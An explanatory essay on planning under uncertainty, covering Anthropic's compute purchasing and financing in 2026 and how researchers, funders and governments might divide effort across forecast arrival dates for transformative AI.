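An AI company has much less time to gather information before it invests than a coastal town considering a sea barrier. It needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI systems, and it must reserve a data centre one to two years before it knows how much customers will pay to use it. It cannot easily wait until a project is worth well above its cost, as the investment thresholds described earlier would suggest, because it would have nothing to sell when the customers came. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, a company loses its profit margin if it buys too much compute and loses customers to its rivals if it buys too little.

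The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful case because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained its buying plan before the results were known. The company later had to disclose its contracts when it sold shares to the public.

### The plan in February 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei in February 2026 why Anthropic was not buying far more compute (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Amodei was confident in his forecast of AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two, but not about how soon revenue would follow. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or possibly as many as five.

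Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) had grown about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion. After two more years at that pace, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Serving that demand might have meant committing to buy $1 trillion of compute a year for perhaps five years. The table shows how much money the company would then be short if growth were slower.

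| Growth from $10 billion at the start of 2026 | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Yearly shortfall against $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1,000 billion | none |
| Slightly slower than tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but starting a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even the $800 billion case would bankrupt the company and that no hedge could prevent it. Anthropic therefore bought enough capacity to serve strong growth but not the full tenfold growth, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

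Profit margins give some protection. In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to research. Sales could fall a third below the forecast before the company lost money. Researchers can use whatever capacity customers don't, but their work brings in no revenue that year.

### Eighty-fold growth

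In May 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*). Sales roughly tripled in those three months, and would grow 80-fold, as the title suggests, only if that pace lasted a year. Tenfold annual growth would have multiplied them by about 1.8, from $9 billion to about $16 billion by the end of March, but they reached about $30 billion. The research group Epoch AI puts the figure for May at more than $47 billion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

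Paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, its rival OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said they were cancelling. Anthropic admitted that three software bugs had also degraded the tool for several weeks, so not all of their complaints were about capacity.

In April, Anthropic signed a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for five gigawatts of capacity. It also agreed to spend over $100 billion with Amazon across ten years for up to five more. Neither deal solved the immediate shortage, so Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, an AI competitor. That deal brought 300 megawatts within a month, and Anthropic raised its usage limits. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes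 Anthropic as having been surprised by demand.

### Ruin as a limit on expected value

A hypothetical example shows why a company might plan to be short of capacity. The company can buy 20, 50 or 100 units at 0.6 each. Demand will be 20, 50 or 100 units, with probabilities of 10, 20 and 70 percent. Customers pay 1 for each unit they use, and unsold capacity earns nothing.

| Capacity bought | Demand 20 | Demand 50 | Demand 100 | Average profit |
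|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 50 | −10 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 100 | −40 | −10 | 40 | 22 |

To maximize average profit, the firm should buy 100 units. An extra unit is worth buying whenever the chance of selling it is higher than its cost divided by its price. That ratio is 60 percent here, and the firm has a 70 percent chance of selling all 100 units.

But suppose the firm has reserves of 15. If it buys 100 and demand is 20, it loses 40 and goes bankrupt. If it buys 50, it loses at most 10 and survives, but its average profit is 5 points lower. That difference is the price of robustness, the expected payoff given up by choosing the robust option over the one with the highest expected value. Buying 50 is also the minimax regret choice, while buying 20 is the maximin choice.

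Average profit alone is a poor guide here because it leaves out the future business a firm loses if it goes bankrupt. A firm that took a 10 percent risk of bankruptcy every year would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. A planner can account for this by subtracting the expected loss of future business from the average profit. If that business is worth F, buying 100 is worth 22 − 0.1F, so buying 50 is better whenever F is above 50. That is only about three years of profit at 17 a year, and most growing firms would value their future at more than that.

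The largest safe purchase has a simple formula:

safe capacity = (revenue in the worst case + reserves) ÷ cost per unit

With reserves of 15, the firm can safely buy (20 + 15) ÷ 0.6, or about 58 units. With reserves of 40 it can buy 100, so a richer firm may sensibly choose a plan that would ruin a poorer firm with the same forecast. In February Amodei accused unnamed rivals of spending without understanding the risk. He may have been right about some of them, but Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent, up to $185 billion, and both could pay for a mistake out of their other businesses.

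### Was the cautious plan a mistake?

The shortage alone doesn't show that it was. The firm in the example is right to buy 50 if its future is worth enough, even though seven times out of ten it will wish it had bought more. Amodei was also explaining purchases for 2027, while the spring shortage came mostly from Anthropic's ordering decisions in 2024 and 2025.

Later results suggest that Anthropic did underbuy but could bear the consequences. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Amodei has said that a company in this business makes a profit when it has underestimated demand. The shortage was also partly due to Anthropic's priorities. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving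 customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

Growth then slowed. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, it would reach an annualised rate near $117 billion at the end of 2026, above the $100 billion on the tenfold path. At the end of 2027 it would be near $520 billion, about half of what that path requires. A company that had signed for $1 trillion of compute for 2027 would have appeared on track through 2026 and then gone bankrupt. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again, but Amodei had to allow for the possibility that it would not.

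On this evidence, refusing to buy for the tenfold path seems to have been necessary to avoid ruin, even though it contributed to a shortage. A better criticism is that Anthropic could have arranged more capacity that it had the right, but not the duty, to use. It escaped the worst of the shortage because a rival had a whole data centre to rent at short notice, which Anthropic could not have counted on when planning.

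### Contracts that move the risk

The firm in the example could buy 50 units and pay a supplier 4 for the right to buy another 50 at a price of 37 once it knows demand. It would lose 14 if demand is low, make 16 if it is middling and make 29 if it is high. Its average profit would be 22, the same as for buying 100 outright, and its reserves of 15 would be enough for it to survive in every case.

The supplier now bears the risk. It spends 30 to build the extra units and roughly breaks even on average, but loses 26 if the firm does not need them. A supplier with many customers may be able to rent the units to someone else. It can offer the contract at a low price only if its customers do not all cut back at once.

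Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX come close to such a right. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The full term would cost about $45 billion, but at any time Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion. But SpaceX can also leave, and it is most likely to want its chips back when compute is scarce.

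Leases spread the risk more widely. Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors lent $34.5 billion to a company created solely to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits when such systems sell, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, with its losses reportedly capped at $29 billion. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent. The difference in interest comes to up to $660 million a year on the larger portion, though some of it exists because those lenders are also repaid first. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

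The deals for the buildings have a similar structure. Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion for five sites, which the cloud company Fluidstack rents and passes on to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the losses. At one site the lease lasts ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each, so the tenant can keep a good site without committing to it for twenty years.

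Such guarantees are weakest when demand for AI collapses, which is when they matter most. If Anthropic stopped paying then, Broadcom would have to take over the lease or sell the chips to buyers facing the same fall in demand, and its own sales would be falling too. Pindyck's steel plant lost its resale value because its potential buyers were in the same downturn.

Other terms postpone the risk or increase it. Broadcom has also agreed to lend up to $42 billion to cover Anthropic's chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9 percent interest is added to the debt, so $42 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to nearly $65 billion. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so that money may be unavailable when sales disappoint, which is when Anthropic would need it.

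Most of Anthropic's commitments are firm. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the company's $895.4 billion in total commitments in early November, about a quarter, was subject to conditions or termination rights. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although payment is due only as they deliver it. Customers have committed to far less. In June, contracts for future sales came to about $10.8 billion, and many customers can cut their use with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years and agree to a minimum spend.

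The safe-capacity formula gives a rough test of Anthropic's present plan. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the latest total falls before the end of 2030. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October and raised $93.5 billion in its share sale. If sales stayed at the third-quarter rate, they would bring in about $286 billion by the end of 2030. The total of $510 billion would cover the commitments and leave $58 billion for salaries and all other expenses over more than four years. If sales fell by a fifth and stayed there, almost nothing would be left. The company could therefore probably survive without sales growth until the end of 2030, but it could not survive a lasting slump without new money or renegotiated contracts.

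### The case for buying more

Patel argued that Amodei's caution did not fit Amodei's own forecast. People earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, so a data centre full of AI geniuses would be worth trillions even if existing companies were slow to hire them. They could start their own companies or do AI research. A rival that bought three times as much compute might gain a permanent lead.

Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, so $1 trillion a year of compute would not produce much more progress than $300 billion, and that a rival who spent that much might go bankrupt first. He also thought the industry as a whole was already building for his forecast, adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year to reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $3 to $4.5 trillion a year.

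Anthropic treats a shortage of compute as a serious danger. It told investors that its ability to develop and run its best models depends on access to ever more compute. Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's main suppliers are also competitors, who may meet their own needs first. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing data centres that it will equip itself.

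The example can include this danger too. Let F, the value of the firm's future business, be 100, and let G be the part of it that the firm permanently loses if it turns customers away. Buying 100 is now worth 22 − 0.1 × 100 = 12, and buying 50 is worth 17 − 0.7G. Buying 100 is better if G is above about 7, so the prospect of losing just over 7 percent of its business to rivals would justify a one-in-ten risk of losing all of it. The threshold is this low partly because high demand is seven times as likely as low demand.

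The argument between Patel and Amodei therefore depends largely on whether customers who leave come back. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the limits and outages in the spring, so its customers did not leave in large numbers. That is some evidence that G is small for a company with a product people want, though a research lead might be harder to win back than a customer.

If every firm buys for high demand, capacity becomes plentiful and prices may fall. At a price of 0.8 a unit, the firm would need a 75 percent chance of selling its extra capacity to justify buying it. Its chance is only 70 percent, so it should not buy the extra capacity at that price, even with unlimited reserves. Anthropic warned investors that it might have to cut its prices.

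### The sell-off and the Bank of England's warning

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in November 2026. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, above their IPO price of $83. They fell about 10 percent the next day, and Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that investors doubted spending on AI would pay off soon enough. By 24 November the shares were below $83, according to CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026).

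This does not show that demand for compute had fallen, or that Amodei had been right to hold back, because a share price reflects what investors expect over many years, what return they require and what they think other investors will pay. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) explain that a price can look too high either because investors are wrong or because the analyst's model omits some source of growth. They recommend judging each layer of the industry separately, since chipmakers may have solid profits while some data-centre developers do not. In May they concluded that the technology was a real revolution with bubbles in parts of the market. A buyer of compute would learn more from how much of its capacity customers use, what they pay, and whether they renew.

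In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. It said the financing was increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which made stress in one area more likely to spread. Anthropic's arrangements fit this description, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all its suppliers, investors and customers. The Bank was warning about how far losses would spread if demand fell short, and did not estimate how likely a shortfall was.

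In August, Epoch AI concluded from the lending to Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute. Lenders had backed a young company when a larger one shared the risk, but they made those loans before the sell-off. If they now want better terms, it makes sense to buy less capacity even if the demand forecast stays the same. In the example, raising the cost of a unit from 0.6 to 0.75 lowers the average profit from buying 100 units to 7, below the 9.5 from buying 50.

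## Dividing effort between early and late transformative AI

A company that buys too much compute finds out within a year or two, but people who prepare for transformative AI, for example by doing or funding safety research, may not learn whether they planned for the right date until the AI arrives. They depend on forecasts of when that will be, and forecasters disagree by decades.

### Broad timelines

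In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should hold broad timelines, which spread the odds over many years, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts still disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are wrong. The experts' individual forecasts are also wide. Ord's has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years. It concerns AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

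Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known forecasters of early transformative AI. Ord uses his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27 percent. The median is 2030, and there is a 10 percent chance that it will take more than 25 years. By US presidential term, the chances are 28 percent for the term that ends in January 2029, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for all later terms. A plan made only for the most likely term would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

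In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares a minister who takes uncertainty about AI timelines as permission to pick the most convenient date to a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year. He says a sensible town would prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and start building earthworks in case it doesn't. He also rejects waiting for a better forecast, because he expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude responses will be possible.

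The same reasoning applies to a single project, such as Ord's five-year book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5, so the book's expected value is 80 percent of what it would be if there were certainly enough time. More generally, if q is the chance that transformative AI arrives before a slow project is finished, the slow project is better than a quick one when, if finished in time, it would do more than 1 ÷ (1 − q) times as much good. The threshold is 1.25 times when q is 20 percent and twice when q is 50 percent. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

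He makes one correction in favour of quick work. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so work done now has extra value. If that doubles the value of the quick project, the book has to do 2.5 times as much good to be worth writing.

### Probability times leverage

The best way to divide a budget between early and late transformative AI depends on how likely each future is, how much good a unit of effort would do if it occurs (its leverage), and how quickly returns diminish. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money aimed at a future adds the same amount of good. If p is the probability of a future, L its leverage, and x the share of the budget aimed at it, the best division maximises the sum of p × L × ln(x) over all futures.

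The last unit of money in a future adds p × L ÷ x. If this were higher in one future than in another, moving money there would help, so at the best split it is equal everywhere. The organisation should therefore spend in proportion to probability times leverage:

x = (p × L) ÷ (sum of p × L over all futures)

| Presidential term | Probability, and share at equal leverage | Share if leverage is double in the current term | Share if leverage is half in the current term |
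|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 44% | 16% |
| Next | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| The one after | 13% | 10% | 15% |
| Later | 24% | 19% | 28% |

When leverage is equal across periods, the organisation divides its effort in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Doubling the leverage in the current term raises that term's share of effort from 28 percent to 0.56 ÷ 1.28, or about 44 percent.

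Under this rule, covering every term matters more than settling the exact shares, because only large mistakes do much harm. An organisation that overlooks the doubled leverage and copies the forecast does as well as one that chose the right split with 5.5 percent less money. With equal leverage, an organisation that puts 85 percent of its budget on the most likely term and 5 percent on each of the others does only as well as one that chose the right split with half the money.

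### Other kinds of returns

If returns are linear, meaning each unit of money does the same good however much the organisation has already spent, the whole budget should go to the future where probability times leverage is highest. If leverage is equal across futures, that is the next presidential term. Once leverage in the current term passes 1.25 times the leverage elsewhere, the whole budget should move to the current term. Under the logarithmic rule, the same increase in leverage would raise the current term's share only from 28 to 33 percent.

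Many activities probably lie between the two. If quadrupling the money doubles the result, each period's share is proportional to the square of the product of its probability and its leverage. Doubling leverage in the current term then raises that term's share from 28 to 61 percent.

A minimum scale also concentrates spending. If no programme achieves anything with less than 20 percent of the budget, the 13 percent for the third term achieves nothing. The organisation must either raise it to 20 percent or drop that term and split the budget 32, 40 and 28 percent among the others.

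### What leverage depends on

Total effort on the problem will be smaller if transformative AI arrives early, which is a reason to favour preparing for early arrival. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of effort is inversely proportional to that total. If the total grows by 25 percent a year, it will be about six times as large in eight years, and an extra unit will be worth about a sixth as much.

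Growing resources favour late dates, because money can earn returns and researchers can train other researchers. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much work on AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, enough to multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6 in eight years. But if a donor's savings and the whole field's effort both grow at 25 percent a year, after eight years the donor has six times as much money, and each unit of it does a sixth as much good. Saving for later does more good only if the savings grow faster than everyone else's effort.

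The third influence is how much early work helps if AI comes late. Suppose each unit of effort aimed at an early date is also worth t units of effort in the later futures, while effort aimed at later dates does nothing for the early one. The best share for early work is then its ordinary share divided by (1 − t). If half of the early work carries over (t = 0.5), the 28 percent share doubles to 56 percent.

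This depends on early work helping in the late future while late work mostly doesn't help in the early one. If half of the work aimed at late dates also helped in the early future, the organisation should aim nothing specifically at the early date, because its later work would already cover it well enough. A half-written book or a half-trained official is little use in a crisis, so early work probably carries over better than late work. Forethought's note gives the example of a research community that forms around urgent problems and moves on to others if AI is slow to arrive. But an organisation cannot do all the early work first, because some late work has to begin now. Allan Dafoe, for instance, was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years before governments were competing to hire its specialists.

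### Researchers and funders

Forethought's note also compares leverage if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Work to prevent AI from taking over the world is worth the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two of the researchers estimated how good it would be by multiplying their probabilities that humanity:

- avoids a tiny group seizing nearly all power
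- avoids other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics
- leaves enough power with people whose values are good enough
- avoids later failures to improve those values or to reach fair bargains

| Date of fully automated AI research | Estimate by the first researcher | Estimate by the second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first researcher's listed probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. Either way, 2035 scores best on both estimates. A few people are more likely to seize power if AI arrives in 2027, and authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence by 2045. The researchers' figures differ by a factor of three to five, but only the ratios between dates matter for dividing effort. Preventing a takeover is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as in 2027.

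Someone should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if their work would reduce the risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much then as on a later date, leaving aside how likely each date is. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition, but funders probably do not, because new projects cannot usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A slower transition might also let funders hire many AI researchers, so the note recommends that they concentrate on dates nearer 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways should focus on even later dates, because their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, and the note considers avoiding one more likely on long timelines.

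The allocation rule can show how much this changes the split for each group. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk twice as much in an early future as in a later one, and a funder half as much. Dividing by 1.4, the middle of the note's range, gives the early date a leverage of about 1.4 for the researcher and 0.36 for the funder. With Kokotajlo's odds for the presidential terms, the researcher should direct 36 percent of their effort at the current term, and the funder 12 percent of their money.

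The two researchers warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. Their numbers are too sensitive to such changes to decide how anyone should divide their effort. The distinction between researchers and funders is more reliable because it depends on how quickly each can use resources.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

People who favour concentrating on early dates say that work aimed at them has more leverage and a decent chance of being needed. A post on the blog Multiplier summarises the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's arguments that few people are working on the problem yet, and that anyone planning for the next two years knows roughly which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter, whereas anyone planning for 2040 has to guess.

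The post adds that the most important decisions may come some time before or after the technology arrives. Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028, but thought decisions made before 2029 accounted for only about 15 percent of the importance. The blogger multiplied Greenblatt's figures for importance by a guess at the leverage in each period.

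| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

These weights can reverse a career decision. The post imagines someone who could take a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective until 2036. By the end of 2028, the worker has done two years of work and the student none. By the end of 2032, the worker has done 6 years and the student the equivalent of 5.6. By the end of 2036, the totals are 10 and 11.2. If the important decisions fall at the end of each period, the degree gains about 0.3 years of work on Greenblatt's figures alone. Adding the leverage weights turns this into a loss of about 0.6 years.

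The blogger adapted the leverage figures from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be quite wrong. If leverage were the same in all later periods, the degree would stop being worthwhile once work before 2029 had about twice that leverage.

Forecast timelines have also shortened since Ord wrote. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but the change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They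 put the chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027 at between 35 and 65 percent. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had put the chance at 28 percent by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project's main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI now caused about 80 percent of the extra speed, which implies that AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. The project's August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent.

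METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At the same 80 percent, AI's contribution would be a speedup of between about 1.1, which is hardly noticeable, and 2.5. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, some from different data, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Other observers have moved in the same direction. Ord's essay cites Dwarkesh Patel's earlier median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person. In November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he expected superintelligence by 2030. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of AI able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

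### A median of 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

Their main disagreement is about whether AI can speed up its own improvement without more chips or more real-world data. If better AI can use the same resources much more efficiently, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the world might see ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 percent chance of this in the next three years.

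Ord has a related reason for doubt. He says recent gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and that there is little theory of how AI would reach a superhuman level elsewhere. An AI learning to run a café profitably would first have to run a great many unprofitable ones. METR's index consists mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable results, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly AI is improving at other tasks. The timelines therefore depend partly on whether AI research relies more on checkable tasks or on judgement, which the two camps have not settled.

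The table shows the share of a budget that the logarithmic rule assigns to the case where transformative AI arrives before 2029. The columns use Erdil's probability, Kokotajlo's probability from Ord's essay, and 50 percent as a low reading of Kokotajlo's view in November.

| Leverage before 2029, compared with later | 20% chance | 28% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 11% | 16% | 33% |
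| Equal | 20% | 28% | 50% |
| Double | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Triple | 43% | 54% | 75% |

Disagreement about leverage changes the early date's share of the budget about as much as disagreement about dates does, yet most arguments about strategy are about dates. Someone who accepts Erdil's odds but thinks early work has triple the leverage of later work should spend more on the early date than someone who accepts the 50 percent figure but thinks early work has half the leverage. If the early date has a 50 percent chance and leverage is equal, half the budget goes to later dates. At Erdil's odds, if early work has double the leverage, a third goes to the early date.

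Events will settle the disagreement slowly. Suppose a board gives equal weight to Erdil's 20 percent chance of transformative AI before 2029 and the 50 percent estimate. If 2029 begins without transformative AI, the board should raise its trust in Erdil's forecast only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. By then it will have spent more than two years' budget, so it needs a division of effort it can justify now.

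### One person and the whole field

An organisation can divide its budget four ways, but a person who divides a career like that may do nothing well. Ord argues that individuals should specialise while the community covers every plausible arrival date for transformative AI. People who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to spend ten years building an institution or rising to a senior government post should not give it up because AI might come first, even if they would then regret the lost years.

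This follows from the allocation rule. One person's effort is tiny compared with the whole field's, so the returns to that effort are nearly linear, and it makes sense to put all of it in one place. The best place is where the right share of the field's effort most exceeds its actual share. The actual shares below are invented, and the right shares assume doubled leverage in the current term.

| Presidential term | Right share | Actual share | Relative value of one more person |
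|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 44% | 60% | 0.73 |
| Next | 27% | 20% | 1.37 |
| The one after | 10% | 5% | 2.03 |
| Later | 19% | 15% | 1.25 |

A newcomer who is equally good at everything should prepare for the third term, even though AI is less likely to arrive then than in any other period on the list. Someone three times as effective at urgent work as at anything else should still do urgent work, because 3 × 0.73 is more than 2.03. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar point to Qureshi (2026) in May. A new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage, so they don't need to plan for the same date.

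Ord says it is hard to know how effort is actually divided across the full portfolio. He thinks governments pay too little attention to early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. The Multiplier blogger suspects that the safety field's division of effort is not far from the 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent in the earlier table.

Without that information, choices that make sense individually can produce a poor division of effort. The November forecasts gave thousands of people the same reason to switch to short projects. Each could be right to switch, given what the others were doing the day before, but together they could leave almost nobody preparing for the later dates. Large funders are better placed to prevent this because they can see many projects at once. They could publish how much of their money is aimed at each period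 and offer long grants to people whose work will take ten years.

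## Public preparation for transformative AI

A researcher can specialise in one arrival date for transformative AI and trust others to cover the rest, but a government has to prepare for all of them. It also works slowly, since hiring experts, passing laws and agreeing rules with other countries can each take years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of this problem published early that year, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the first draft under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it.

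The researchers rate trends in compute and investment as strong signals and forecasts of specific years as weak ones, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. They want officials to prepare for AGI arriving early even if they think it unlikely, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan.

### Spending that does not depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are worth making on any timeline from policies that make sense only on a particular one. For a government, the investments worth making on any timeline are:

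- technical experts on its own staff
- the ability to test AI systems
- a way to track how AI capabilities are changing
- forums for working with other countries

Public investments that do not depend on one kind of AI should keep their value. For example, a team that has learned to test language models can probably learn to test whatever replaces them.

Strict near-term safety rules, by contrast, depend on AGI coming early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it coming late. The researchers do not reject such policies, but they ask officials to state which date each one depends on and to reconsider it as evidence comes in.

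"Worth making on any timeline" is a weaker claim than it sounds. A testing institute is better than nothing for almost any arrival date of transformative AI, but that is the easiest test of a no-regret move. A treasury would also want to know what else the money could buy. The researchers' examples use 2030 and 2050, which leaves out the shortest forecasts.

### Does preparing too little cost more than preparing too much?

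A common argument holds that governments should plan for early arrival even if it is unlikely. It has four steps:

1. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, the harm could be severe. Companies might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulation might be chaotic.
2. If it does not arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has lost only the cost of starting early.
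3. Much of that spending is useful anyway, because the country still has its experts, testing facilities and monitoring.
4. Preparing too little could therefore cost far more than preparing too much.

The argument also assumes that the preparation would work. Let p be the chance of early arrival, H the harm if it finds the country unprepared, r the share of that harm a programme would prevent, V the programme's expected value for other purposes, and C its cost. Then

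net gain = p × r × H + V − C

Suppose the probability of harm, p, is 10 percent, the size of the harm, H, is $2 trillion, and a $5 billion testing programme would prevent 1 percent of the harm and be worth $4 billion for other purposes. The expected harm prevented is worth $2 billion, so the net gain is 2 + 4 − 5, or $1 billion. A second programme with the same cost and effect but no other use would lose $3 billion. Its supporters can justify it by raising their estimate of H to $20 trillion, which turns the loss into a gain of $15 billion, and nobody can prove that estimate wrong.

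The main reply that Sarma and colleagues report is that the argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, because people can defend every extra measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The reply also includes an objection to the second step, which is that premature rules can burden new companies more than established ones, obstruct open-source developers and restrict the use of AI for defence. People tend to underrate these harms because they are spread thinly and partly invisible, as nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. A rule that weakened a country's defences could even make r negative.

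The researchers recommend looking for robust actions. This favours the testing programme, which has other uses, but gives little guidance on the second programme. The formula helps slightly more. Because H is the same for both programmes, the choice between two purely precautionary measures depends on how much harm each would prevent per dollar, which officials can at least investigate. The argument from lopsided costs is therefore a good reason to have a preparation budget, but it does not justify any particular item in it.

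### Test results for security, wages for jobs

Sarma and colleagues match each kind of policy to a different signal. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capability, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. Officials therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. A test result is only part of the assessment, since an attacker may face practical obstacles that the test leaves out.

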